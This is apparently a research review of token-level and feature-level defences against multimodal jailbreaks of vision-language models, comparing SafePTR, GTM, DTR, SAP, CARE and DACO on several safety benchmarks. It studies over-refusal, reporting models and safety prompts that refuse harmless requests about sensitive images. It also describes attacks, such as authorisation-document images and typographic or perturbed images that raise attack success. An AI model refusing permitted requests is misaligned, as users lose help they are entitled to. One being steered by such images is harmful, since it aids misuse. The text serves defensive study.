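SafePTR also prunes a tenth of the request's text tokens and adds an instruction to answer safely. In Wang and colleagues' results on FigStep, SAP left attack success at 47.8% with TRIM and 41.8% with FasterVLM when it acted only on visual tokens. When it acted on text tokens too, attack success was 8.2% and 12.6%, much closer to SafePTR's result. Most of SafePTR's near-total effect may therefore come from its changes to the text, and pruning visual tokens may contribute something closer to the nine points from removing the foreground.

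## What if the same image is harmful with one request and harmless with another?

Suppose one user asks which century the pistol on the workbench dates from, and another asks how to use it against a neighbour. Only the second request is harmful, but both users sent the same photograph, which most models turn into identical visual tokens. A defence that examines only those tokens must treat both users alike. The harmless case matters as much as the harmful one, because hiding the pistol from the model also affects its answer to the first user. Some token scores also depend on the request and could in principle separate the two cases, but there is very little evidence on how well they do it.

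### Memes with harmless twins

Researchers studying hateful memes encountered this problem early. A caption such as "Time to clean up the neighbourhood" is harmless over a photograph of volunteers with bin bags but hateful over one of an immigrant family. Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset (2020) has 10,000 memes and pairs hateful ones with harmless versions that use a different picture. A classifier that reads only the caption gives both versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

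*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuPHI, a test set that keeps the picture and changes the caption. The researchers started with picture descriptions and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together, and generated the pictures. A language model then wrote a harmless caption for the same picture, and people checked the caption. MuPHI contains 659 harmful memes and 971 harmless ones. In one harmful meme, hundred-dollar bills emerge from a small machine beside the words "look like a million bucks". Together, the picture and the words suggest counterfeiting.

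The table shows macro-F1, which weights the harmful and harmless classes equally. Random guessing scores 50. In the "stepwise" column, the model first described the picture and the caption separately.

| Model | MuPHI | MuPHI, stepwise | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 75.6 | 53.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 57.0 | 63.2 | 45.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 | 71.1 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 | 67.0 | 63.1 |
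| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 71.7 |

The open models called too many harmless memes harmful, and only GPT-5.5 reliably recognised the harmless ones. When Saha and colleagues had another model grade the explanations of six open models, at least 87.5% described the picture and the words adequately, but only 52% to 76% adequately explained why the combination was harmful, so perception was not the main problem. On matched pairs, the best rate of getting both versions right was 35% on MuPHI and 25% on Hateful Memes.

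Training on one labeled dataset often transferred poorly to others. After training on MuPHI, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 91.6 on MuPHI but only 54.1 to 66.0 on three sets of real memes. Training on Hateful Memes transferred better, raising the model's MuPHI score from 47.6 to 74.8. Hateful Memes is also a noisy benchmark, since earlier work found inconsistent labels in it and many of its memes depend on outside knowledge, such as old television shows.

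In both datasets the caption is part of the image, so the picture and the words both reach the language model as visual tokens. The tokens over the machine show nothing dangerous, and neither do those over the words, but deleting either group would remove the harmful meaning. An ablation would therefore find both groups necessary. The image encoder may combine the two in some tokens, because each patch's representation can include information from other patches. If it does, the open models use that combined information poorly.

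### Requests that depend on the scene

In a conversation, harm usually depends on the user's request and the image together. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, built MSSBench from 1,960 request-image pairs, half of them safe. In one example, the same question about how to practise running appears once with an image of a clear path and once with an image of a cliff edge, where the model should point out the danger.

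In 2024, models mostly answered requests whether the scene was safe or unsafe. LLaVA-1.6 responded appropriately to 99.1% of the safe chat scenes and 1.7% of the unsafe ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 94.8% and 43.5%. Asking models to reason explicitly about safety improved their responses to unsafe scenes but worsened their responses to safe ones.

Newer models score higher. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.3% on safe chat scenes and 82.5% on unsafe ones, or 88.4% overall, and that GPT-6 Luna scored 65.8% overall. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2024, because Zhou and colleagues graded free-form answers, while the newer figures seem to come from asking models for a "safe" or "unsafe" label.

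The correct answer can also often be guessed from image size. A rule that calls a scene unsafe if the image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels scores 82.3%, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models. The sizes differ because the safe images are COCO photographs and the unsafe ones came from a web search. Barrios and Barrios therefore selected 88 pairs with matching sizes. On these pairs, the rule scores 50%, but Claude Opus 5.5 scores 92.0% and GPT-6 Luna 66.5%, so the best model was not relying on image size.

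A model can also detect a danger without mentioning it. In one example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, with a picture taken either from above a rail yard or from the track itself. In 92% of 150 such pairs, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene a higher probability of being unsafe than the safe one. When it simply answered the request, it warned of a risk in 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B ranked the pairs correctly just as often, but it warned of a risk in only about a quarter of both safe and unsafe scenes.

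These cases are a problem for any defence that removes dangerous content. If it deletes the track from the picture, the model has no reason to warn the photographer, because the request is harmless on its own and the scene now looks safe. The same would hold for benchmarks that extend the idea, such as *MCBench* (2026), which adds sound and speech to the image.

### Varying the image and the request together

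A test that varies only the image or only the request can fail to measure the combination. In HoliSafe, another safety benchmark, each pair consists of two requests about the same image. Barrios and Barrios found that for seven of 14 open models, the request alone separated safe from unsafe cases better than the request with the image. A high score on HoliSafe is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image.

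He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, avoid this by crossing two images with two requests. In one of their examples, a picture shows a damaged part of a lifting sling and another shows a different part of it. One request is about lifting a load, and the other is about a lesson in which the sling carries nothing. Only the damaged part combined with lifting counts as a risk from the combination. Let $f_{ij}$ be 1 if image $i$ and request $j$ are risky together and 0 otherwise. The interaction is

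$$\Delta = (f_{00} - f_{01}) - (f_{10} - f_{11})$$

For the sling, the interaction is $(1-0)-(0-0) = 1$. A detector that uses only the image gives $f_{00} = f_{01}$ and $f_{10} = f_{11}$, so its interaction is always 0. A detector that uses only the request also has an interaction of 0. A detector that adds an image score to a request score and applies a threshold can reproduce the sling pattern, but not a case in which each image makes a different request dangerous.

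Current small models do badly on this test. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B did not label all four combinations correctly in any of the 60 groups with a non-zero interaction. JudiAct, a safety model that He and colleagues trained on such comparisons, labelled all four correctly in 19 of those groups.

MMJailBench covers one side of this design in much more detail. Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful intents with six phrasings and five kinds of relevant picture, and gave each instruction both as text and as writing in an image, for a total of 16,320 inputs per model. They also compared the relevant pictures with neutral ones and with no picture.

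| Picture | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature | 35.5% |
| Noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% |
| Professional role | 43.6% |
| Task scenario | 44.9% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |

An image of an authorisation document raised attack success by 13.0 points, while an image of a dangerous scene raised it by only 8.5. The same document would be harmless with a question about its date, so its danger comes from the request. Phrasing affected attack success much more than any picture did, with a gap of over 40 points between the most and least successful styles. Instructions written in the image succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the same instructions given as text, and models misreading the image explained little of the difference.

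Blank pictures had a small effect, which seems to conflict with the large shifts in refusal that Zhang and colleagues found when they added one. If the table averages over several models, shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. MMJailBench contains only harmful intents, so it cannot show whether an identity card makes models more helpful to people with a legitimate reason to ask.

### What the causal mask rules out

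When the image comes before the request, the causal mask sets a strict limit on what a score for visual tokens can do. The visual tokens enter the language model without any information about the request, and they can attend only to the system's instructions and to one another. If their hidden states don't depend on the request at one layer, they can't depend on it at the next. By induction, for system instructions $s$, image $I$ and any two requests $x$ and $x'$, every visual position $i$ satisfies the following at every layer $l$:

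$$h_i^l(s, I, x) = h_i^l(s, I, x')$$

A score computed from these states alone is therefore the same for both requests, so a defence that prunes by that score removes the same tokens in both cases.

No amount of training lets a detector that uses only the visual states distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one about the same image. Suppose a test set pairs each of 500 images with one harmful and one harmless request. The detector gives each image the same verdict both times, so it gets 500 of the 1,000 cases right, the same as random guessing would on average. It can still be useful if pictures of weapons usually come with harmful requests, but then it relies on how often they do, and it wrongly flags the harmless requests about those pictures.

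Pruning that ignores the request removes the same tokens from an image every time, but the effect of removing them depends on the request. Deleting the pistol's tokens stops a model from explaining how to use "the object on the left" but doesn't affect its answer to a question about the colour of the wall. This kind of pruning fails when a harmless request, such as a question about how old the pistol is, needs the same tokens as a harmful one.

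The defences differ in how far the limit applies to them.

| Score for a visual token | Can the request change it? |
|---|---|
| Distance from a stored safety sentence | No |
| Prominence within the image encoder, as in vision-centric pruning | No |
| SafePTR's distance from an instruction placed after the request | Yes, through the instruction |
| SAP's distance multiplied by attention from the text | Yes, through the attention |
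| GTM's gradient of the state that predicts the first word | Yes |
| DTR's effect on the refusal score at the last token | Yes |

SafePTR makes little use of this freedom. The request can change which visual tokens rank highest, but not how many of them SafePTR prunes.

A score that depends on the request also may not track harm. A nurse who asks whether a wound looks infected and an attacker who asks how to make it worse both direct the model's attention to the wound. The wound's tokens would strongly influence both answers, so attention and GTM's gradient could flag them either way. DTR's score is better suited to the task because the last token's state combines the picture with the request and tracks refusal. In the bomb example, DTR lowered many weights for the harmful request and few for the harmless one, but one picture is too little evidence to show that it does this reliably.

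Zhang and colleagues found separate evidence that the last token's state affects refusal. They measured the average change that a blank image causes in this state at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding this change to 100 harmless requests without an image raised the number of refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64, while random changes of the same size had no clear effect. About half of the image's influence on refusal can therefore act through this single position, where the model has already combined information from the image and the request.

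### Where the argument doesn't hold

This limit applies to the models used in most of the localisation experiments. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) confirms that the LLaVA series uses a causal mask for both visual and text tokens. *RI-Prune* (2026) gives the usual input order for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision as system instructions, then images, then the question.

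The prompt determines whether the image comes before or after the request, and the same model can accept either order. Zhang and colleagues put the image after the request in 19 of their 22 settings, so the visual tokens could attend to the request but the request's tokens could not attend to the image. The hidden states of the request's tokens were therefore identical with and without the picture, yet refusal still changed clearly in 14 of the 19 settings. Long conversations mix the two orders, since the tokens of a picture sent in the second turn can attend to the first question but not to the third.

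A defence could therefore put the request before the image, so that its scores for visual tokens depend on what the user wants. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-VL-8B's visual hidden states when it received an image and a question with those for the image alone. With the question after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and the system instructions accounted for the difference. With the question first, the average was 0.86, and similarity fell as low as 0.62 for some patches. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, the logit lens decoded some patches as "ahead" and "chase" instead of "boy" and "running".

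Putting the question before the image made the answers worse, however. On NaturalBench, a set of matched visual questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 35.1% to 27.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to everything. The token that starts the answer paid little attention to the earlier question. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the loss. Abhinandan and colleagues tested only ordinary questions, so we do not know whether the altered visual states separate harmful from harmless requests.

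Some models do not have this limit. In *PaliGemma* (2024), image tokens and the user's prompt can all attend to one another. *LLaDA-V* (2025) has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. In these models, a score computed at the image positions can depend on the request even when the image comes first.

### What counts as losing the image

A defence that keeps the image should still let a journalist find out what weapon a soldier is carrying in a news photograph, a nurse get an accurate description of a wound, and a moderator learn why a meme is hateful. The moderator's request is the hardest because the model needs the picture, the caption and the connection between them.

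MM-Vet and MME hardly test whether a defence preserves harmless uses of sensitive images. Most of their images are everyday ones, and neither benchmark has a category for sensitive images. If two of MM-Vet's 218 questions involved a weapon, a defence that erased every weapon would lose at most 0.9 points, less than the differences that researchers dismiss as noise. Chen and colleagues criticise safety prompts for making models mistake a toy water gun for a real weapon, but they measured SafePTR's utility only on MM-Vet and MME.

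The defences would probably perform differently from each other on a proper test. SafePTR restores the tokens it prunes after two layers, so LLaVA could probably still name the soldier's weapon. GTM is more likely to fail, because it permanently zeroes the most influential 5% of tokens, and the journalist's question makes the weapon's tokens influential.

A better test would pair each sensitive picture with two requests that need the same content, one harmful and one harmless, and check whether the answer to the harmless request is correct. If a defence removes the tokens that show a wound and the model then describes the skin as healthy to a nurse, the answer is dangerous even though the model didn't refuse. Counting refusals would miss this failure, which is the one token removal is most likely to cause.

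### Refusing harmless requests

Existing benchmarks mostly count refusals. *MOSSBench* (2024) tests whether models refuse harmless requests because of what a picture shows. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), it has 300 harmless image-text pairs, including cases of exaggerated risk, though some are close to being dangerous. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) tests for both missed harm and excessive caution, using one set of requests and images that are harmful only together and a separate set for excessive caution.

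Safety prompts can do badly on such tests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a safety instruction made Qwen3-VL refuse 40.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, but hardly affected another model, VisionReasoner. SafePTR, which appears to leave a safety instruction in the input, and AdaShield, which relies on one, may therefore also cause models to refuse harmless requests.

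The picture's content doesn't always cause these refusals. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of a set of harmless but risky-sounding requests without an image, and 74.1% when a blank image was added. A benchmark of sensitive pictures therefore needs a blank image as a control, to separate the effect of a weapon or wound from the effect of adding any picture.

More refusals of harmful requests don't necessarily mean better judgement either. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory:

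$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share to its position on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that refusals distinguish better between the two kinds of request. Without an image, the LLaVA-1.5-7B version trained on safety examples refused far more harmful requests than the version trained without them. But it also refused more harmless requests (56.8% against 20.9%), and its $d'$ was slightly lower (0.96 against 1.11).

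Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. VLGuard's standard method searches responses for phrases from a fixed list. *Compositional Unalignment* points out that the list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers, so the method overstates excessive refusal. A careful answer to the nurse could be counted as a refusal if it used one of these phrases.

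Newer work also allows for answers between full compliance and refusal. For the request "Describe this image", *DUAL-Bench* (2025) distinguishes a direct answer, a refusal, and a safe completion that helps the user while avoiding harm. He et al. use four actions: allow, warn, ask for clarification, and refuse.

They also tested separate safety models that check each request before Qwen3-VL-4B answers it. The strictest one, GR-Omni-7B, raised the average score on five benchmarks of harmful requests from 76.5% to 92.7%, but lowered the average on four benchmarks that reward appropriate help or depend on context from 67.2% to 47.8%. JudiAct improved both averages, to 86.2% and 69.8%, and raised the MSSBench score from 57.3% to 64.7%. But on SIUO, which pairs images and requests that are harmless separately but risky together, JudiAct lowered the share of answers that were both safe and useful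 from 47.3% to 43.7%.

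## Can harmful features be removed while the token is kept?

Deleting a pistol's tokens also hides the pistol when a user asks a harmless question about it. Since one token can encode an object's identity, colour and setting, a defence could keep the token and subtract only the harmful part of its vector. Researchers have cut attack success rates this way, with a moderate loss of utility. But they mostly edited hidden states that already combined the image with the request, and in the closest test on selected visual tokens, they removed cats and other ordinary objects.

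### Subtracting a direction

If harmful content lies along a few directions in hidden-state space, a defence can subtract it in the same way that Steinberg and Gal suppressed the writing signal. With a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 spanning those directions, the operation on a hidden state $h$ is

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Here $U^{\top}h$ measures how far $h$ extends along each harmful direction, and multiplying by $U$ turns these measurements into the vector to subtract. The subtraction doesn't change the part of $h$ perpendicular to those directions.

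Useful content survives intact only if it is perpendicular to what the defence removes. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, "weapon" is the direction $u$ = (1, 0) and "metal" is the direction $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). A token over the pistol contains 2 units of weapon and 5 of metal, giving the vector $2u + 5v$ = (5, 4). Projecting out $u$ leaves (0, 4), which removes the weapon and some of the metal. The metal alone has a dot product of 5 with $v$, and the remaining vector has 3.2, a loss of 36%. The share lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, here 0.6². A token over a spoon, $5v$ = (3, 4), also becomes (0, 4) and loses the same amount of metal, even though it contained no weapon.

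An *oblique projection* avoids this loss by using both directions. It writes the pistol's token as $2u + 5v$ and subtracts only $2u$, which leaves the metal component, $5v$, intact. However, this requires a known direction for everything worth keeping. The result, (3, 4), also still extends 3 units along $u$, so later layers that respond to this direction may still react as if a weapon were there.

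### From unsafe channels to a safety subspace

Fu, Lou and colleagues present CARE, a defence that uses projection, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026). Their "channels" are whole parts of layers rather than single neurons. They chose them by blocking different layers and measuring how often attacks succeeded. Blocking layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision raised attack success the most. They conclude that unsafe behaviour passes through these layers, but the result more likely means that these layers help the model to refuse.

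In the three layers tested in LLaVA-OneVision, bypassing the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, raised attack success more than replacing attention with a uniform pattern. CARE therefore edits the feed-forward output.

To find the harmful directions, the researchers ran attack inputs and ordinary COCO photographs through the model. They kept the eighth of the tokens that scored highest on a measure of relatedness, which for visual tokens meant relatedness to the text. They then looked for directions $u$ along which the attack tokens vary much more than the ordinary ones:

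$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

Here $C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices of the attack tokens and the ordinary tokens, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of their variances along $u$. If the variance is 8 for attack tokens and 2 for ordinary ones, $\lambda$ is 4. CARE selects the 256 directions with the highest $\lambda$, separately for visual and text tokens. It then projects them out and replaces part of what was removed with an activation from harmless inputs.

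A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a direction tracks harm. The attack images included FigStep's pictures of text, so a direction that tracks text on a plain background could also rank high.

The published formula, $I - UU^{\top}$, is also not a true projection, because the method scales each column of $U$ to give ordinary tokens a variance of 1 along it, which does not give the column a length of 1. The formula would subtract four times the harmful part if a column had length 2, reversing it, and only a quarter if the length were 0.5. Unless the code rescales the columns, CARE does not exactly remove the harmful subspace.

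It still works well. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-VL. In the perturbed images, each pixel value can change by up to 64/255.

| Version | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Perturbed, toxic text | Perturbed, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.0 | 36.3 | 61.1 | 73.2 |
| Random control | 22.3 | 36.1 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| Text directions only | 10.7 | 26.7 | 46.1 | 30.2 |
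| Visual directions only | 14.3 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 27.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 10.7 |

The random control, presumably a projection along random directions, changed almost nothing. SafePTR and GTM lack this kind of comparison, and here it shows that the choice of directions matters. Directions learned from visual tokens also helped most against perturbed images that provoke toxic text. (The results for LLaVA-OneVision are similar but less reliable, since Fu and colleagues give its undefended rate on JailBreakV as 45.7% in one table and 22.0% in another.)

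However, "visual" describes where CARE learned the directions, not which tokens it edits. The formulas apply both projections to the same activation and take a weighted average of the results. CARE therefore doesn't show that harm can be subtracted from the image tokens that cover a pistol. The choice of layers also matters less than CARE's search for them implies. In Qwen2.5-VL, average attack success was 11.5% with edits in the middle layers, 12.1% in the early ones and 13.8% in the late ones.

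CARE lowered MM-Vet scores by 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2 for LLaVA-OneVision on a sample of 100 questions. According to the supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, adding 500 photographs from Flickr to the ordinary examples raised the MM-Vet score from 61.4 to 63.8. Some of the "harmful" directions may therefore have carried ordinary content that varied little in the COCO photographs. CARE also raised the refusal rate on a set of difficult but harmless requests from 15.1% to 21.9%.

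ShiftDC corrects a hidden state along a single direction between harmful and harmless prompts. On the same model, it came fairly close to CARE, with attack success rates of 11.2% on JailBreakV and 10.3% on MM-SafetyBench. CARE, which uses more directions, had a clearer advantage on perturbed images.

### Splitting a token into features

A direction that separates attacks from photographs can mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a very long list of features:

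$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, and $z_k$ is the feature's strength in this token, which is zero for nearly every feature. The autoencoder learns the directions by reconstructing many hidden states as accurately as it can from few active features. A defence can then remove feature $k$ by subtracting $z_k d_k$. As in an oblique projection, this removes only the amount the autoencoder attributes to that feature.

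On visual tokens, the features often don't correspond cleanly to a single concept. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found features that fired in scattered, unrelated regions. One that matched a park bench also fired on the grass. Features at layer 15 scored 0.87 for text but only 0.49 for images on a measure of how consistently each one represents a single concept. If a "pistol" feature also fires on dark patches of the workbench, subtracting it would alter those patches too.

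Liao and colleagues' structured version groups patches that attend to one another and lie close together. During training, one penalty discourages a feature from firing in several groups, and another encourages the patches within a group to share a few features. At layer 15, this raised the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching group from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this gain is expected, because the same procedure produced the groups used for training and measurement. The experiments did not test harmful content.

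Even a feature that fires in the right place may not represent what it seems to. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found features that fired on nearly the same patches but encoded different properties, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. They distinguished these features by changing their strength and reconstructing images from the edited vectors. But changing a patch feature's strength moved the measured response in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Reconstruction errors may explain some of the failures. The tests used only image encoders, so they don't show which features a language model uses when it answers.

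### Subtracting a cat from its tokens

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, came closest to the experiment needed to answer this question. They built LLaVA-type models and trained the adapter so that an existing sparse autoencoder for text, with labelled features, could also reconstruct the visual tokens. In 100 COCO photographs, they then subtracted an object's feature only at the tokens inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. The table shows how many descriptions still named the object and how many contained invented details.

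| Image encoder | Object gone, nothing invented | Object gone, details invented | Object still named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| I-JEPA | 8 | 25 | 67 |
| CLIP | 18 | 4 | 78 |

With DINOv2, removal nearly always worked, but half the time the model replaced the removed object with something that wasn't in the image. After the researchers subtracted "cat" from a picture of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting on the couch. The same procedure on a news photograph might give a journalist a false description, such as a soldier holding a camera.

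Removal mostly failed with CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The token where an object's feature was strongest lay inside the object's box only 20.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for DINOv2. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, however, found that overwriting an object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 usually stopped the model from naming it. The two results are compatible because overwriting removes everything in a token, whereas subtraction works only if the chosen feature matches how the token represents the object. The special training also mattered. When the adapter was trained in the ordinary way, the model still named the object in 88 of 100 descriptions, even with DINOv2.

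In one example, Kravets and colleagues added a "danger" feature to the tokens over a dog, and the model's answer changed to describe the dog as not safe to approach. This shows that such a feature can affect an answer, but not that subtracting it from a dangerous picture would prevent a harmful answer.

### Suppressing harmful features

Larger safety tests exist for edits elsewhere in the model. *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DACO, which edits the last token's hidden state while the model writes its answer. The researchers collected over 400,000 captioned pictures for about 15,000 concepts. For each concept, they computed a direction, which is the difference between the average hidden state for examples that match the concept and the average for examples that don't. They used these directions to initialize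 a sparse autoencoder and label its features. A stronger model rated the concepts as desirable or undesirable. DACO sets the undesirable features to zero and strengthens the desirable ones.

The table shows safety scores before and after. An answer the judge called controversial counts as half safe. MMMU is a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Model | Safety on MM-SafetyBench | Safety on JailBreakV | MMMU accuracy |
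|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% → 98.4% | 54.3% → 84.1% | 54.6% → 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.9% → 99.5% | 20.3% → 80.3% | 34.6% → 33.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.9% → 98.7% | 64.9% → 97.0% | 66.3% → 62.0% |

An oblique projection that used the concept directions without an autoencoder did worse than DACO on Qwen2.5-VL, with a JailBreakV score of 75.2% and MMMU accuracy of 49.6%. DACO strengthens desirable features as well as removing undesirable ones. The strengthening also made answers safer and lowered MMMU accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much of DACO's improvement comes from removal.

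DACO's features also track topics because of how they are built. Its concept directions come from comparing pictures and captions about a subject with others that are not about it, and the stronger model rates each concept without seeing any user's request. A "weapon" direction built this way would activate on a museum's question about a pistol as well as on a threat. In one example, a user asks for an advertisement for a family beach and the picture contains cigarettes, so DACO's answer warns about smoking before providing the advertisement. The practical drawback seems small, however. On MOSSBench's harmless requests, DACO raised refusals only from 9% to 11%, while a safety prompt raised them to 22%.

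In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between topic and danger more directly. They studied inputs that are harmful only because of how the image and text combine. For Qwen3.5-9B and LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge image safety, they pooled each input's hidden states into one vector and trained a classifier to label the input as harmless, openly toxic or implicitly toxic.

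The classifier for Qwen3.5 was 88.2% accurate on groups of examples it had not seen. But it gave implicit toxicity an average probability of 0.81 when the input had both image and text, and 0.82 without the image, so it was responding to the text rather than to the combination. For LlavaGuard, accuracy fell from 91.3% on a random split to 33.4% on unseen groups, about the same as guessing among three classes.

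To isolate the combination, the researchers subtracted what each part contributes alone:

$$r = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{text}} + \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector for harmless inputs. This worked for LlavaGuard, where the probability fell from 0.86 with both parts to 0.02 with the text alone, and accuracy on unseen groups rose to 98.4%. For Qwen3.5, the text alone still scored slightly higher than the full input. A feature that predicts harm very well can therefore carry almost no information about whether this image makes this text dangerous.

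Features were also suppressed with a sparse autoencoder. In LlavaGuard, limiting four to eight selected features brought the classifier's probability of implicit toxicity to zero and left harmless inputs nearly unaffected. Limiting only one made harmless inputs look openly toxic, and limiting many more than eight damaged them again. No range worked in Qwen3.5.

Removing the selected directions had a much smaller effect on LlavaGuard's written answers. Park and colleagues removed them while the model responded to 200 pairs of safe images and safe texts that tend to produce unsafe answers. Attack success fell from 95.5% to 92.0% (seven answers) with GPT-5.2 as judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% (15 answers) with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The edit was weaker here than in the classifier test, and later steps may have compensated for it. A signal that a classifier can no longer detect may still influence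 what the model writes.

Features may be more useful for detection, where a mistake doesn't alter the image. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports strong results in detecting adversarial images from their features, including images made with types of attack absent from training.

### Attention heads that produce toxic words

A defence can also weaken the attention heads that write harmful content into the hidden states. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads of Mistral-7B, a text-only model, by how well a list of toxic words accounted for their output, then reversed the sign of the top 32 heads' outputs (about 3% of all heads). The number of toxic answers fell to 66% of its original level on one test set and 49% on another. Reversing 32 random heads in the same layers instead resulted in 113%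 and 95%.

Toxicity here means offensive language. Polite instructions for hurting someone might contain no toxic words, so this result may not apply to jailbreaks.

Basile and colleagues suppressed words for colours, sentiments and quantities in LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model. Reversing 16 attention heads almost eliminated these words from captions, while a measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "a small dachshund wearing a sweater".

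Heads are not always specific to one concept. Those most relevant to recognising handwritten digits and house numbers also mattered for traffic signs, probably because many signs contain numbers. Similarly, a head that helps the model describe weapons could also be needed to describe tools. The toxicity results in *Head Pursuit* come from text alone, but other work does examine heads and safety in vision-language models, for example *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025).

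### Features or whole tokens?

Subtracting features has a clear advantage over deleting tokens when dangerous and useful content share a patch. Deleting a token that covers the pistol's engraved date removes the date too, while subtracting a "weapon" feature could leave it readable. When the two kinds of content are in different patches, overwriting tokens is already precise, as Liu and colleagues found with their staged photographs. Overwriting also doesn't depend on a feature being labeled correctly.

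Feature methods need more preparation than token methods. SafePTR and GTM compute their scores without any training, and DTR needs only 64 text prompts. CARE needs examples of attacks, which may not resemble future ones. DACO needs hundreds of thousands of captioned images and a trained autoencoder for each model. After that setup, it adds only about 15% to the time per word or word piece.

Both approaches risk confusing topic with danger, but this is harder to avoid for features in the visual tokens. When the image comes before the request, a "weapon" feature in its tokens is equally strong whether a historian or an attacker is asking. CARE and DACO can take the request into account because they edit states that have access to it. However, they do not act on the image tokens, where a defence could remove the danger before it reaches the text.

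None of these experiments subtracts a dangerous concept from chosen visual tokens of a harmful image and then checks both safety and utility. Researchers could run such a test on the workbench photograph with existing tools. They would subtract a "pistol" feature at the pistol's tokens, and compare this with overwriting the same tokens and with subtracting an unrelated feature of equal size. After each change, they would give the model the attacker's request and a harmless question about the engraved date. If subtraction stopped the harmful answer as often as overwriting did but left the date readable, it would be the better defence.

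## Would token-level defences work in deployed systems?

Token-level defences add little to a model's running time, so the delay is unlikely to stop anyone from using them. It is much less certain that they would work on current models or withstand attackers who know about them. Most of the tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which dates from 2023, or other small models, and none used attacks computed to get past the defence.

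The table compares the four defences that act on individual tokens. SafePTR hides the tokens least similar to a safety instruction for two layers, GTM zeroes the most influential visual tokens, DTR scales down those that weaken refusal, and SAP moves attention away from ten suspect tokens.

| Defence | Access needed | Models tested | Time without and with it | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
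| SafePTR | Hidden states | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 3.52 s, 3.67 s | No test reported |
| GTM | Gradients | Qwen2-VL-7B, Phi-3-Vision, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 s, 3.50 s | Left to future work |
| DTR | Hidden states and gradients | Two 7B LLaVA models, MiniGPT-v2, InternVL2.5-26B, Llama 4 Scout | 3.65 s, 4.01 s | Approximated |
| SAP | Hidden states and attention weights | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.9 ms, 57.2 ms | Argument from cost, no test |

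### Who could use them

All four defences need access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model through an online interface don't have. Chen and colleagues therefore say that SafePTR does not suit black-box models such as GPT-4. But the company that runs such a model has full access to it and could build in any of these defences.

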